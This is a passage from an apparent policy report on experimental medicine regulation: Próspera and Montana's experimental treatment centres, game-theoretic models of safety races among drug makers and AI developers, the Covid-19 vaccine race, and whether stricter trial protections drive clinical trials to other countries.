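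A second Minicircle study combines follistatin with klotho, a protein linked to ageing. The study has no placebo group (Tundra Space, *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*) and an age range of 50 to 80 (CenterWatch, *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*). Flook (2026) reports in *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* that Minicircle has also opened a waiting list for people who want klotho therapy this year in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama, although nobody has yet tested the therapy in rigorous trials. We don't have a reliable count of the people Minicircle has treated, but Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023) describes visitors who had already come for the follistatin injection.

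The zone's legal position is poor. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the laws behind the zones had been unconstitutional from the start, because they violated constitutional articles on territory, justice and economic planning that nobody may amend (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). Próspera kept operating and is pursuing an arbitration claim of $10.7 billion against Honduras (El Mostrador, 2026, *Próspera*). In September 2026 it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The state attorney responded with a criminal complaint against two people, alleging treason and usurpation of public office (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Próspera proposed talks the next day (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). Cruz (2026), in *Investing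 in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, still described the zones as legally void that month. In late October Tercera Información, which opposes the zones, reported a new push to bring them back and protests against it.

This matters to patients as well as investors. A patient injured in Próspera can't be sure which court would hear the claim, or whether Honduras would recognise that court's judgment.

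### Montana's experimental treatment centres

The federal Right to Try Act lets terminally ill Americans who have run out of approved options try drugs that have passed phase 1. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) describes how Montana widened its own version in 2023 and went further in 2025, despite scepticism in both parties. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025) creates licensed centres that can sell such treatments. Patients don't have to be dying, or even ill, but they must have evaluated the approved alternatives, have a recommendation from their health care provider and give informed consent. The consent may refer to "desired health outcomes" instead of a disease.

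The state licenses the centre and leaves approval of each treatment to a review board. The final rules, in the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), require the board to have at least five members, including a doctor, a researcher and an ethicist, none of whom may have a financial or personal interest in the centre. But the centre sets up or hires the board, so it could replace a strict board with a more lenient one. The Expedited IND pilot has the same conflict of interest, but in Montana no regulator has to review the treatment after the board does.

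Centres must tell the state about deaths and other serious adverse events within five days. The board must publish a summary of safety and treatment outcomes at least once a year. If it judges a treatment low-risk, the centre can supply it to private doctors elsewhere, who must report side effects to the centre within 24 hours.

The patient normally pays for everything. If the patient dies during treatment, the heirs don't inherit the debt. The patient agreement must reproduce in full a section of Montana law headed "Immunity From Suit", so patients can at least see before signing that suing may be difficult. The act also prevents licensing boards from disciplining doctors solely for recommending an experimental treatment.

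The rules took effect on 25 July 2026, and the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services (2026) tells applicants that they may not admit patients until they are licensed. Few people, if any, can have been treated in a licensed centre by the end of the year. Federal law still generally forbids companies to ship an unapproved drug between states without an IND or another exemption, and the federal Right to Try Act doesn't cover healthy customers.

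| | Próspera | Montana |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a treatment | No agency has to; the company chooses or proposes rules and buys insurance | A review board that the centre sets up or hires |
| Who bears the cost of harm | The insurer, if the policy covers it and a court enforces it | Often the patient, depending on the immunity law |
| What the provider reports | Depends on the rules chosen; in one Minicircle study, participants report side effects online | Serious events to the state within five days; a yearly public summary |
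| People treated | No reliable count; one study aimed for 43 | Few, if any, in licensed centres |
| Legal status in late 2026 | Void under Honduran law, but still operating | In force, subject to federal drug law |

### What the next patient can know

The first premise is about competent adults who understand what they are accepting. The founder of an AI drug company who took his own firm's drug presumably knew as much about it as anyone could, but a customer knows only what the seller or earlier patients disclose.

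Suppose a company runs the same gene therapy trial in two towns, with the same doctors, dose and consent form. The form truthfully says that there are no known serious side effects. Each trial treats 40 adults. Only the first town requires the company to publish the results. Two volunteers in each trial suffer liver damage.

The 40 volunteers in each town were equally well informed, so the self-ownership argument permits both trials. In the first town, the 41st patient can read about the liver damage and decide whether a risk of roughly one in 20 is worth taking. In the second, she signs the same form as everyone before her, but her consent is worse because the company now knows something important that she doesn't. The third premise also fails in the second town, because only the company learned from the risk that 40 people took.

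People who believe in free choice have good reason to support compulsory publication of safety records. Like laws against fraud, it restricts what a seller may conceal and leaves the patient free to accept the risk. A defender of free choice might reply that a patient is already free to deal with a secretive company, just as she may buy a used car without a warranty. But she could pay a mechanic to inspect the car, while nobody outside the company can inspect a safety record it keeps to itself.

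Minicircle's follistatin trial has features of both towns. The company registered it, so outsiders at least know it exists. In Fight Aging!'s *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy*, a participant defends it as a responsible, low-cost trial among educated volunteers who experiment on themselves, but has signed a non-disclosure agreement and won't give details. Those volunteers may be the competent adults the first premise describes, but agreements like this stop them from warning later volunteers.

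Montana is closer to the first town, with some gaps. The medical director decides which events count as serious. The department's April draft, the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), would have required centres to report all adverse events, but the final version covers only serious ones. It also added treatment outcomes to the public summary, but these can be totals for the whole centre, so a patient considering one of six treatments may not be able to tell which ones put people in hospital. The 2025 act also dropped an older requirement that the consent document warn of new or worse symptoms, though the document must still describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes.

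Even publishing all of a small study's results doesn't make it informative. If a side effect affects one person in 100, there is only about a 35% chance that it will appear even once in a study of 43 people. A three-month follow-up will miss a cancer that takes years to develop. Without a placebo group, researchers can measure whether follistatin rises in the blood but will struggle to tell whether participants feel stronger because of the drug or because they expected to.

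### Patients who pay

People often join a trial believing it is meant to treat them, when its purpose is to find out whether the treatment works. Ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. Payment probably makes it worse, since we usually pay doctors for care. In Montana the customer is a patient in a licensed health care facility, with a treatment plan and a doctor's recommendation. The agreement must state which phase of testing the treatment has reached, but a layperson may take "passed phase 1" to mean that the treatment works.

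A company that can already sell its product also has less reason to pay for a large trial that might show the product is useless, and customers who have paid are unlikely to accept an even chance of a placebo. In an American trial, a sponsor needs the FDA's permission to charge for an experimental drug and can generally recover only its costs. Montana's earlier law likewise let patients pay the costs of making the drug, but the 2025 act allows any payment arrangement, including digital currencies. Centres may make a profit, provided they spend 2% of it on access to care for Montana residents.

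The best argument against the second premise is that the FDA's monopoly forces companies to produce evidence they would often prefer not to pay for, which patients everywhere then use. Montana's old law required a treatment to remain under study in an FDA-approved trial. The 2025 act added an alternative, a documented safety record from a "qualified medical institution", which a foreign regulator may oversee. With such a record, a company could stop its American trial and keep selling the treatment.

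Defenders can answer that customers sometimes pay for research that nobody else will fund. Ivan Morgunov, the chief executive of Unlimited Bio, a company incorporated in Próspera, told Pharmaceutical Technology that the lax rules help it work towards a combination of gene therapies against ageing. Charging participants may be the only way to finance some early studies of that kind. This justifies charging for a study that has an end date and a duty to publish, but it doesn't justify selling the same injection indefinitely.

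### Insurance in place of a regulator

Próspera's answer to safety concerns is that an insurer, unlike a trial sponsor's paid adviser, loses money if it is too lenient. The insurer can refuse to cover a reckless company or charge it more, and an injured patient receives compensation, which an FDA review doesn't provide.

But insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay. A gene therapy that does nothing is cheap to insure, so insurance doesn't protect customers from paying for a useless product. If patients sign away their right to sue, the premium falls but the danger stays the same. Premiums don't reflect injuries that appear after the policy has ended or that nobody can trace to the injection. Insurers also need data to set a price, and there are almost none for a new treatment. Insurance therefore works best alongside compulsory publication and courts that will enforce a claim,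 and Próspera can't currently promise such courts.

### Children

Self-ownership gives parents no right to take risks with a child's body, but Montana's act allows a parent or guardian to consent for a minor. A parent may also pay for the treatment, as the Shanghai family did for their daughter, and then almost everyone involved wants to go ahead.

Limiting access to adults, as Minicircle's study of people over 50 does, fully answers this objection. But it excludes some of the patients who could gain most, such as baby KJ, the infant who received a custom-made gene-editing therapy. Defenders who want to include such children need a different principle, that the treatment is in the child's interests, and someone other than the parents and the seller has to check that it is. The FDA did this for KJ when it authorised the treatment for him alone.

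### When the harm spreads

The argument also assumes that harm falls only on the people who take the risk. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's other gene therapy trials, and the field took years to recover. Gelsinger's consent could not cover the patients who then waited longer for unrelated treatments.

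Defenders can correctly point out that ordinary review doesn't prevent such a setback either, since this trial had the FDA's permission and an ethics committee's approval. But investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects, and that the consent form omitted the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment. Publishing this information would have helped Gelsinger make a better decision. After a death, publication also helps other researchers work out whether the dose, the delivery method or something about the patient caused it, and so whether their own trials are dangerous. Insurance can't compensate patients whose trials stop because of someone else's death, and a rule limiting access to adults would not have excluded Gelsinger.

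## When a race rewards firms that skip precautions

All four positions depend partly on how companies behave when a rival might reach patients first. A manager who thinks a safety study is worthwhile may still cancel it for fear that a competitor will skip the same study and take the market. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can help determine when this happens and how strong a check must be to prevent it.

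### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of drug, and the winner earns 100. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance and expects 50. A firm that skips precautions beats a careful one unless its product fails. If the product survives with probability s, the firm that skips expects 100s and its careful rival expects 100(1 − s). If both skip, one of them wins unless both products fail, so each expects 50(1 − (1 − s)²).

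| What the firms do | Under-tested products survive 80% of the time | A regulator rejects half of them, so 40% survive |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One skips precautions | 80 for that firm, 20 for the careful one | 40 for that firm, 60 for the careful one |
| Both skip precautions | 48 each | 32 each |

Without the regulator, a firm does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. It earns 80 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 48 instead of 20 against a careless one. So both firms skip precautions, and both end up slightly worse off than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can fix it alone, because a firm that starts taking precautions while its rival doesn't can expect its earnings to fall from 48 to 20.

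With the regulator, skipping earns 40 instead of 50, or 32 instead of 60, so both firms take precautions. The regulator may then have nothing to reject, so an outsider could easily conclude that it does nothing useful.

Care is the better choice against any rival once s falls below 0.5, which here means the regulator must reject a little over three in eight bad products. Courts have a harder task. If nobody reviews the products and a firm pays damages whenever its own product fails, the damages must exceed 150, or one and a half times the prize, for care to always be the better choice. The figure is that high because a careless firm fails only one time in five. A small company with a single drug would go bankrupt before paying it.

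This example counts only the firms' earnings. Each firm loses just 2 by racing, but the patients who took a failed product may lose far more. The example also treats the prize as equally valuable whenever it arrives, so it ignores patients who die waiting.

### When a rule backfires

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competition between AI developers in which speed is an advantage. Each developer must complete a number of steps to win a large prize, and earns something at each step. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones avoid that expense and move faster but may lose everything in a setback. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, so successful behaviour spreads.

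In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, two careless developers do better than two careful ones as long as the risk of a setback is below a third, because 1.5 times their chance of avoiding one is then more than 1. But careless behaviour spreads whenever the risk is below about 78%. Between a third and 78%, everyone would gain if all were careful, and a rule can bring that about. Above 78%, developers take precautions anyway, while below a third, a rule that slows them down makes them worse off. The range in which rules help grows as more developers join, since it takes only one careless competitor to beat the rest.

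In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and careful developers usually prevail. If the risk in such a race is small, developers may take more precautions than is good for them, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise welfare.

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the 20% failure rate in the two-firm example would fall in the range where rules backfire. But the model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out patients who are injured or cured sooner, so this result doesn't show that a drug regulator should step aside at that level of risk. The model does support a more modest point, also made by advocates of faster review, that a precaution against a very small risk can do more harm than it prevents.

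A regulator often can't tell which range a new technology falls in until many people have used it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, therefore model a scheme that lets developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to take precautions, and punishes only those who sign and then break it. In their simulations, when the danger is small, developers mostly don't sign and skip precautions. When it is larger, the most successful strategy is to sign, take precautions only with a partner who has also signed, and punish signers who break the promise. If the punishment is weak, some developers sign and skip precautions anyway.

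Han and colleagues remark that the model could extend to drugs and vaccines, where a company might depart from a safe trial protocol to be first. They would have to change one assumption, though, because an AI developer that wins can usually release its product and collect the prize, whereas a vaccine maker has to convince the authorities and then the public.

Real people may not respond to risk as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players'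 general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one, and weaker evidence suggested that players who fell behind took more risks.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need confirming. If they hold up, a regulator shouldn't rely too heavily on deterrence. The regulator in the two-firm example also helps by keeping rejected products off the market, even when the threat of rejection hasn't made anyone more careful.

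### The Covid-19 vaccine race

On 11 August 2020 Russia approved Sputnik V, a Covid-19 vaccine from the state-run Gamaleya Institute. The institute had tested it in 76 people and had not yet begun phase 3 trials. The government wanted to win the race and also controlled the regulator, so a rejection was unlikely.

If vaccine makers behaved like the players in the experiment, we would expect Russia's rivals to cut corners too, and some American officials seemed willing to let them. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. In late August Stephen Hahn, the head of the FDA, said the agency might authorise a vaccine before its phase 3 trial had finished.

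On 8 September, however, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi pledged to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. In October the FDA announced that it would want at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half of a trial's participants. This made authorisation before the election practically impossible, and Trump complained that the rule was political.

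The rule caused some delay. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked, applied on 20 November once they had enough follow-up, and received authorisation on 11 December. Pfizer had also dropped an earlier look at its data after talking to the FDA, so the total delay may have been a few weeks. Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by then, so even a few weeks mattered. But few doses were available at first, and a vaccine can't save lives if people refuse it. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September.

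The pledge's effect is unclear. It carried no penalty for breaking it, and it promised little more than the FDA already expected. We have no evidence that any of the nine companies would otherwise have applied early. The pledge may have done more to protect the FDA from White House pressure than to restrain the companies, because the agency can't authorise a vaccine that nobody has submitted.

Firms in this race also had unusually little to lose by taking precautions. The US government had ordered at least 100 million doses from each of several companies, so coming second could still be very profitable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build human-level AI, likewise finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first.

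The companies also had a common interest in public trust, since one dangerous vaccine could have put people off all of them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that face a disaster that would end both their profits. The firms hold back without government orders if the danger is great enough, race if it is small, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before the other notices. The vaccine makers could hide relatively little, because they had registered their trials publicly and in September four of them published their full protocols.

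Fear of lawsuits explains very little of this caution. The US government shielded Covid-19 vaccine makers from nearly all lawsuits early in the pandemic, yet they still finished their phase 3 trials. The need for approval and public trust was enough to make them do so, at least under worldwide scrutiny.

Sputnik V seems to have worked. Interim phase 3 results in *The Lancet* in February 2021 put its efficacy at 91.6%, although outside scientists pointed to inconsistencies and asked for the raw data. A good outcome doesn't make the early approval a good decision, since most of the careless products in the two-firm example also survive. Russia also gained less from being first than it might have hoped. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine, and neither the World Health Organization nor the European Medicines Agency authorised it during the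 pandemic. Distrust of the Russian government and problems at a factory probably contributed, so we can't attribute all of this to the missing trial.

The FDA's rule didn't catch everything either. Rare blood clots linked to the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines became known only after millions of people had been vaccinated. A side effect that occurs in a few people per million will rarely appear in a trial of 40,000, however long the trial lasts.

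### Do drug makers rarely race to the bottom?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug makers don't cut safety to compete, even though reaching the market early is worth a great deal to them. They think the most plausible explanation is that a company that sells a dangerous drug bears much of the cost itself. Regulators can reject the drug, injured patients can sue, and customers can go elsewhere. Together these checks raise the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

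*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) repeats the argument and states that racing to the bottom on drug safety "remains rare". But it relies on Askell and colleagues, who offered an explanation and did not count cases, so it is not independent support. A few pages later, it also gives a counterexample in which the makers of the painkiller OxyContin learned how addictive it was and kept marketing it aggressively, which helped cause the American opioid epidemic.

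The FDA had approved OxyContin, but neither its oversight nor liability stopped Purdue from making misleading claims about the drug. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives agreed to pay about $635 million over those claims, while OxyContin brought in tens of billions of dollars over its lifetime. A penalty that small compared with the prize would not change a firm's choice in the two-firm example. OxyContin is a better example of indifference than of a race, though, because no rival forced Purdue to mislead doctors. The Trovan trial in Kano is closer to a race, because Pfizer had to start before the epidemic ended.

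The claim is mostly right about the evidence a company needs to sell a new drug in a country with a strong regulator. It holds less well for what a company does after approval and for trials in places with little oversight.

The prospect of a final review also does less to discourage cutting corners in first-in-human trials, because a small company's valuation usually jumps when they begin, so its founders can make some of their money long before anyone decides whether the drug may be sold. If they sell the company after phase 1 and the FDA rejects the drug five years later, the buyer bears most of the loss, unless weak evidence had already lowered the price. A final review therefore can't fully replace a check by a regulator or an ethics committee before the first dose.

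### Whether AI developers face comparable checks

Askell and colleagues expect all three checks to work less well on AI. Customers, and often developers, can't easily tell how safe a complex system is. Much of the harm falls on people who never chose the product, such as a defendant whose judge uses a biased risk score. When many systems contribute to a harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, a court will struggle to hold any one company responsible. A very large accident could also cost more than the developer can pay, which is the bankruptcy problem from the two-firm example on a larger scale.

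| Check | Drug makers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Normal for new drugs | Uncommon, except in China and for some products such as medical devices |
| Liability | Well established, but weak when penalties are small or the company is poor | Unsettled, and harm is often hard to trace |
| Reputation | Doctors and insurers can compare trial results | Customers can rarely judge safety for themselves |
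| Who bears the harm | Mostly people who take the drug | Often people who never used the product |

Governments have done more since 2019. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get approval before release. China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. Chinese developers face something like drug approval, but the reviews also cover political content, so passing one is not necessarily evidence of safety.

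The closest American counterpart to the vaccine pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing development, described it as only a start.

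Like the vaccine pledge, the accord has no penalties. But the accord largely leaves the companies to supervise themselves, while the vaccine makers had promised to satisfy a regulator that could refuse their products. The accord also sets no limit on speed, which Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers its main weakness.

In Gan's model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule set in their joint interest would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Forcing every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, lowers the risk only to about 54%. These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario and are not estimates,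 so the comparison between policies is more useful than the figures themselves. Audits can make each laboratory safer, but each still gains as much as before by going faster. If one slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

The FDA's two-month rule was the kind of shared limit on speed that Gan's model supports. It applied to every company that wanted to sell a vaccine in the United States, including any that had not signed a pledge, so none of them fell behind a domestic rival by waiting.

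### Mutually assured deregulation

Opponents of AI rules often argue that a country can't risk having them while a rival is racing ahead. Abiri, a law professor, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it rests on three false assumptions: that a lead gained by dropping rules will last, that rules greatly slow companies down, and that winning the race makes a country safer.

Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On the third, the article argues that racing gives every country's enemies the same dangerous tools a few months later. If each country drops its safeguards because the other might, both end up more exposed, as in the two-firm example.

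The second assumption bears most directly on medicine. Abiri notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012, while the number of approvals rose. The agency had gained deadlines, clearer procedures and the money to meet them. This is good evidence that a regulator can do the same kind of check much faster, but weaker evidence that checks add little delay, because reviewing a finished application takes up only a small part of drug development time. More than half of new approvals also use expedited programmes, some of which accept less evidence at first, so part of the gain may come from a lower standard. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules slow companies down, and gives American banking regulation as an example.

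An opponent of AI rules can accept most of this and still point out that, even if mutual deregulation is bad for everyone, it doesn't follow that a country should keep its own rules after its rival has dropped them. In the two-firm example, both firms know they would be better off if both took precautions, but a firm that takes them alone gets 20. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but is hard to achieve beyond a state's own borders.

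This reply depends on the payoffs being those of a prisoner's dilemma, which some critics of racing deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too and probably overestimates what it would gain by winning. If they are right, holding back can be in a country's own interest even without an agreement.

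The reply is weak for drugs in any case, because a country that keeps its standards still protects its own patients, whatever its rivals do. A foreign company has to meet those standards before it can sell there. Russia's approval of Sputnik V did not oblige the FDA to allow it in the United States. An AI system is much harder to keep out, since people can download a model from abroad, and a cyberattack that uses one can do damage in a country that never allowed its release.

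## Whether countries that tighten their rules lose trials

A country with strict standards can keep a foreign drug off its market, but it can't make a company run a trial there. The race-to-the-bottom argument depends on two testable claims: that trials leave a country when it strengthens protections for trial volunteers, and that governments then weaken those protections to win the trials back. If trials leave and the government keeps its stricter rules, the country loses some business, but volunteers in the remaining trials keep their protections.

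### Where the trials are

Much of the alarm in Washington comes from Bollyky's figures, which put China's share of the world's new trials at 1% in 2009 and about 30% in 2024. Other counts give quite different pictures. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers and sells trial data, counted 5,318 trial starts worldwide in 2024 (Business Wire). American sponsors accounted for 35% of them, Chinese sponsors for 30% and European sponsors for 21% (Drug Store News). L.E.K. Consulting (2025) counts the trials that companies from any country start in China. Jain, in *China’s Clinical Trial Boom*, uses the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a research brief, uses a commercial database of registrations from around the world.

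| Who counted | Chinese trials | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| IQVIA, 2024 | About 1,600 | Behind, 30% against 35% |
| Jain, 2023 | Nearly 2,000 | About level |
| L.E.K. Consulting, 2024 | 2,694 | Behind, at about 0.8 times the US number |
| Stanford SCCEI, 2024 | More than 5,000 | Ahead since 2020 |

The trial phase also matters. China passed the United States as a location for phase 1 trials in 2021, and in 2025 it had 31% of them, compared with 27% for the United States.

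These totals can't be used to determine whether trials moved. A country that hosts 200 of the world's 1,000 trials has a 20% share, which falls to 14% if other countries add 400 new trials, even though none has left. Most of China's growth comes from new trials rather than relocated ones. Chinese companies account for 88% of the increase since 2015, according to Stanford SCCEI, and more than 80% of the trials they started in 2024 had sites only in China. American and European companies placed only about 5% of their phase 1 activity there in 2025.

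Australia is a better example of trials moving between countries. American companies still run most of their phase 1 trials at home, but a growing number go abroad for the first human trial, more often to Australia than to China. Australia has comparatively few trials, with roughly a thousand newly notified each year. But North American companies sponsor a large share of its phase 1 cancer trials, and many of those could have taken place in the United States.

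### India after 2013

People who argue that tighter rules drive trials away most often cite India. Its regulator approved about 500 trials in 2010, about 260 in 2012 and 107 in 2013. In January 2013, after scandals over consent and unexplained deaths, the government made sponsors pay for the care of injured participants and compensate them. The Supreme Court then required researchers to film each participant giving consent. Later rules limited each investigator to three trials at a time and excluded hospitals with fewer than 50 beds.

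Some sponsors left India. The US National Institutes of Health suspended roughly 40 trials there in 2013. But about 60% of the fall in approvals came before the new rules, while parliament and the courts were criticising the regulator. In late 2013 the Supreme Court also made the government re-examine more than 150 trials it had approved. So part of the fall came from officials withholding approval rather than sponsors going elsewhere.

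As first written, India's compensation rule also had the unusual flaw of covering injury from a drug's failure to work and from the use of a placebo. Most experimental drugs fail, and sponsors run trials to find out which ones do, so they could hardly estimate what they might owe. India might have lost far fewer trials under a rule that covered only injuries caused by the trial.

India narrowed that clause in late 2014 and dropped the three-trial limit and the bed requirement in 2016. New rules in 2019 gave the regulator 90 working days to decide on an application, or 30 if the drug was discovered in India. If the regulator misses the 30-day deadline, the application is approved automatically. The 2019 rules kept compensation, free medical care for injuries and the registration of ethics committees. IQVIA (2026) reports that the share of trials sponsored by Indian companies has grown by 109%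 since 2019. But India started from a low base, and the figure doesn't show whether foreign sponsors came back.

### Europe's directive and its replacement

The European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials, which member states had to apply from May 2004, required every drug trial to have a regulator's authorisation and an ethics committee's approval. Each country ran its own procedure, so a trial in ten countries needed ten applications, and countries could reach conflicting decisions. The European Commission later reported that applications fell from more than 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,800 in 2011. The average delay before a trial could start had grown by 90%, to 152 days, and companies needed about twice as many staff to handle the applications.

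The Commission did not blame the directive for the whole decline. The decline began three years after the directive began to apply and coincided with a financial crisis. Europe also had no common register of trials before 2004, so there is no good baseline.

The replacement, a 2014 regulation in use since January 2022, kept both reviews but let a sponsor send a single application for all the countries in a trial. It should help show whether sponsors minded the protection or the duplication. If duplication had driven sponsors away, some should have returned, but so far few have. Europe's share of commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, according to the European drug industry's federation. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) uses a broader measure that counts every country taking part in each trial. By that measure, Western Europe still led the world in 2025 with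 27%, but use of the region had fallen by 17% since 2019.

Much of the fall in Europe's share of trials comes from China's growth, and the new system's online portal had a difficult start, so the fall doesn't show that protections for participants were the problem. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the number of new trials in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 9.8% in Europe and by 12% in the United States compared with a year earlier, but one quarter is too little to show a recovery.

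### Trials after the data-protection laws

Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022), in *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, examined whether the number of new clinical trials changed after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. The regulation limits how organisations collect and use personal data, and California passed a similar law a month later. The researchers analysed 249,387 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2011 and July 2021, sorting countries into two groups. The first contained the EU and its associates, the United States, and places such as Japan and Canada whose protections the EU considers adequate, and the second contained all other countries. For each group, they fitted a straight line to the monthly number of new trials before May 2018, extended it, and tested whether the later months departed from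 it.

Phase 1 and phase 2 trials rose significantly above the line in the second group, but did not change significantly in the first. Company-funded trials increased by 18% in the second group and stayed flat in the first. Growth tended to be larger in countries with weaker civil liberties. The correlation was −0.48, which means that the liberties score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in growth between countries. A second registry, run by the World Health Organization, gave broadly similar results, but also showed a drop in some later-phase trials in the first group.

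Yom-Tov and Ofran suggest that this may be evidence of ethics dumping, but admit that they can't prove the laws caused it. There are good reasons to doubt that the laws did. On the main registry, countries without data protection gained trials, but countries with it did not lose them. China is in the group that gained trials, has a low civil liberties score, and was reforming its drug regulator in those same years. Turkey, Mexico and Hong Kong had some of the largest increases, and all three had their own data-protection laws.

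The laws also give sponsors less reason to move than the study assumes. A European company must still follow the European regulation when it runs a trial in Egypt. California's law did not take effect until 2020 and largely exempts clinical trials. However, trials that spanned both groups of countries grew by only 2%, against 13% for trials that stayed within one group, as we would expect if the regulation made it harder to send patients' data across borders. That would be a drawback of the law, but it is different from sponsors moving trials to places where patients have fewer rights.

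### China's reforms of 2015 to 2018

China tightened one kind of check without obviously relaxing others in exchange, and its number of trials multiplied. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Regulation for Innovation* that China's drug regulator had a backlog of 18,597 applications at the end of 2014, after receiving 8,868 that year and finishing 5,261. From 2015 the regulator charged higher fees and used the money to expand its review staff from about 70 to about 800 by 2018. It also published its criteria and aimed to decide on trial applications within 60 working days. In the same period it inspected trial data and raised the penalties for falsifying them.

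Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drugs. In categories where the wait for approval fell by an additional 227 days, companies obtained 68% more approvals for human trials between 2018 and 2021. This pattern did not exist before the reform. Half of the increase came from firms new to the business, which were also more likely to try new biological targets. This evidence suggests that sponsors responded to faster reviews, even though the regulator also punished lying more harshly.

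*From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026), which the Stanford brief summarises, attributes more of the growth in China's cancer trials to health insurance than to any other factor. In 2016 China began to negotiate prices for innovative drugs in return for near-universal coverage. Prices of the covered cancer drugs fell by 66% on average, but revenue from them rose by 500%. Trials then grew most in the diseases that gained the most coverage. The paper attributes 43% of the growth in cancer trials to this reform, or 439 of the 1,004 additional trials in 2024 compared with 2016. It attributes another 24% to scientists and scientific knowledge from the United States. Faster trial approval, membership of the International Council for Harmonisation and industrial subsidies together explain less than 1%.

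The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both compare some categories with others, but a faster regulator helped nearly every category at once, so a comparison across diseases may miss much of its effect. About a third of the growth in cancer trials remains unexplained. Conversely, the categories with the longest queues were probably popular ones that insurance also helped, so the 68% may include some of insurance's effect. VoxDev dates China's break from the American trend to 2016–2017, when both the regulatory and insurance reforms were under way.

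It may also be a mistake to divide the credit between insurance and faster approval, because a company gains little from the promise of insurance while its application is stuck behind 18,000 others, or from a quick approval if nobody can afford the drug. Neither explanation involves giving up protection.

### Order No. 818

The hospital route, which bypasses the drug regulator, has a different history. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of the first two gene-edited children, twin girls whose genes had been edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The ethics committee approval was forged. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and since 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant an edited human embryo.

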